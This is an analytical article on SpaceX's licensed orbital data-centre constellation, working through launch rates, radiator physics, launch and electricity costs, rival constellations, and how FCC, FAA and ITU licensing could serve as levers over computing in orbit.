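CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX told investors it expects to begin deployment as early as 2028. To finish by late 2040, it would need more than eight Starship flights every day, not counting those to replace satellites that wear out. Even if lighter satellites or bigger rockets let each flight carry four times as many, SpaceX would still need two flights a day. Amazon's doubt that SpaceX can meet the schedule looks well founded, although its estimate that deployment would take 220 years assumes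 about 4,500 satellites a year, which is too pessimistic if Starship works.

A few gigawatts in orbit are far more plausible. Launching three gigawatts would take 480 Starship flights, or about three years if Starship flew as often as Falcon 9 did in 2025. This would provide as much peak power as several of the largest data centre campuses on the ground.

### Heat and cost

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. On the ground, air or water carries that heat away, but a satellite can only radiate it into space. In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office named heat and collisions as significant challenges for orbital data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026).

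The published dimensions allow a rough check. The power that a surface radiates is

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴,

where ε is its emissivity (how well it radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating), σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), A is the area in square metres and T is the temperature in kelvins. New Atlas gives the radiator an area of 110 square metres and says that it is double-sided, so up to 220 square metres radiate. With a surface at 60°C, or 333 kelvins,

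0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220 × 333⁴ ≈ 138,000 watts.

That is a little over half of the claimed peak. To get rid of 250 kilowatts, the radiator would have to run at about 113°C, which is too hot to cool today's accelerators without a heat pump. The calculation also leaves out heat the radiator absorbs from the Earth.

The design could still work. The computers may normally draw much less than the peak, and the thrusters will use some of the power. But if each satellite can run only about 138 kilowatts of computing continuously, a gigawatt of computing would take more than 7,000 satellites, with a total mass of up to 29,000 tonnes.

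The main economic argument for orbit is that a solar panel in near-constant sunlight produces several times as much electricity as one on the ground. Google researchers who studied a similar design in 2025 thought that launch prices might fall below 200 dollars a kilogram by the mid-2030s. They estimated that, at that price, launching a data centre could cost roughly as much as powering one on the ground. Google is not neutral, since it has its own orbital project and invested in SpaceX in 2015.

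Launching 16,000 tonnes would cost 3.2 billion dollars at 200 dollars a kilogram, or 64 billion at about 4,000 dollars a kilogram, which is near the list price of a full Falcon 9. A gigawatt data centre on the ground uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year if it runs constantly. At 60 dollars per megawatt-hour, its electricity costs about 530 million dollars a year, or 2.6 billion over five years. Five years of savings on electricity therefore wouldn't quite cover the launch, even at the lower price. SpaceX would also have to build the satellites, and technicians couldn't easily replace failed chips.

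Data centres in orbit make more sense as a way to avoid the waits for turbines and grid connections. Developers might accept a higher cost per gigawatt to avoid those waits, but only if rockets became available sooner than turbines.

### Rival constellations and the 2027 conference

Starmind's licence is the first that the FCC has given to a constellation of orbital data centres, but other companies want one. Blue Origin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied in March 2026 for up to 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise. Blue Origin has its own large rocket, New Glenn, so it doesn't depend on SpaceX for launches, but most smaller companies would. The start-up Starcloud also plans to use the laser links of SpaceX's Starlink, according to Carroll, an editor at the trade publication Converge Digest. SpaceX could therefore control whether competitors of its own AI business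 get the launches and laser links they need.

In December 2025, China filed with the ITU for 193,428 satellites, split equally between two constellations. The filings reserve frequencies but do not commit China to building data centres. Under the ITU's deadlines, China needs a satellite in operation by the end of 2032 and about 19,300 by the end of 2034. Advanced Television's *FCC* reports that in September 2025 Carr said China had launched only 120 satellites, apparently referring to its internet constellations. He blamed its lack of reusable rockets. Chinese companies were testing such rockets, so China's launch capacity may grow quickly.

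The ITU's members revise the radio rules at a world conference every three or four years, and will next meet in Shanghai in autumn 2027. The disputed rules include the power limits that protect satellites in high, fixed positions above the equator from interference by low-orbit constellations. Space Intel Report found in June 2026 that American companies wanted looser limits, but European regulators seemed willing to keep the existing ones. The limits do not apply in Starmind's two backup bands, but they affect how much data Starlink can bring down from orbit because they apply in other bands it uses.

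The conference will also consider protecting radio telescopes in designated quiet zones. It has no power over lasers, which fall outside the present definition of radio. To gain any wider authority over orbital computing, it would need the agreement of countries that are competing to build such systems.

Governments can also put pressure on each other through market access. The FCC planned to vote in December on rules that would mirror how other countries treat American satellite operators, according to headlines in SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation* (2026). The rules could help American companies enter foreign markets, but they would matter little to a data centre that needs only a few ground stations.

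### Whether another state could license a refused operator

An operator that the FCC turned down could look for another government to file with the ITU on its behalf. Even a country with a small space industry can make such a filing. In 2021, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of a foreign entrepreneur's company.

In 2017 the FCC refused Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, a licence for four tiny satellites because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. It later paid a $900,000 fine and accepted closer supervision. Swarm still needed the FCC's approval to do business in the United States, and the FCC went on to license its commercial constellation.

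A constellation of data centres would be much harder to move. An American company needs an FAA licence even to launch from another country. A foreign company could avoid this only by using a foreign rocket, and no foreign rocket outside China flies often enough to lift thousands of tonnes a year. American export law has long kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets, and the chips on board may need an export licence too. A friendly government could issue a licence to replace the FCC's within months, but replacing SpaceX's rockets would take many years.

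### Launch as a lever

Teslarati credits SpaceX with about 85 percent of the world's orbital launches. That looks too high, since the world attempted more than 300 launches in 2025, and SpaceX's 165 would be about half. Its share of the total mass launched may well be close to 85 percent, because many other rockets carry much less. Either way, a government that can stop SpaceX's launches controls most of the launch capacity available to anyone outside China.

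The FAA has that power in principle. It must weigh public safety, national security and foreign policy when it licenses a launch, and the national security criterion gives it more room to consider a payload's purpose than the FCC has under its radio rules. But the FAA has shown no sign that it wants to restrict Starship. It has approved launches from a second site, at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*. A general halt to launches would also delay astronauts, military satellites and internet service, so the FAA could single out data centres only by refusing particular payloads.

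The satellite licence is better suited to conditional access. It applies to one named operator, who already has to report twice a year. Anyone with a good telescope or radar can roughly check the number of satellites, and multiplying that number by each satellite's power gives an upper limit on the computing in orbit. As with a data centre on the ground, outsiders could not see what the machines were calculating.

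The legal obstacle is the FCC's reading of its powers. The FCC must decide whether a licence serves the public interest, and it counted American leadership in AI as a reason to approve Starmind. Yet it declined to consider heat, costs or the risk of a space race because they had nothing to do with radio. An opponent could argue that if the FCC considers the benefits to AI when it reviews a licence, it should also consider the dangers from AI. The FCC seems unlikely to accept that argument under Carr, and a court might well want clear instructions from Congress before allowing it.

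Such conditions would have little effect for now. The chips in a large training run exchange results constantly, which is far easier inside one building than across moving satellites. A run using 100,000 accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each would need at least 600 Starmind satellites. Answering users' questions suits orbit better, since each satellite can work on its own. If SpaceX tries to train frontier models in orbit, it will probably first have to return to the FCC for permission to operate above 600 kilometres. Congress has until then to decide whether the FCC may ask about anything besides debris.
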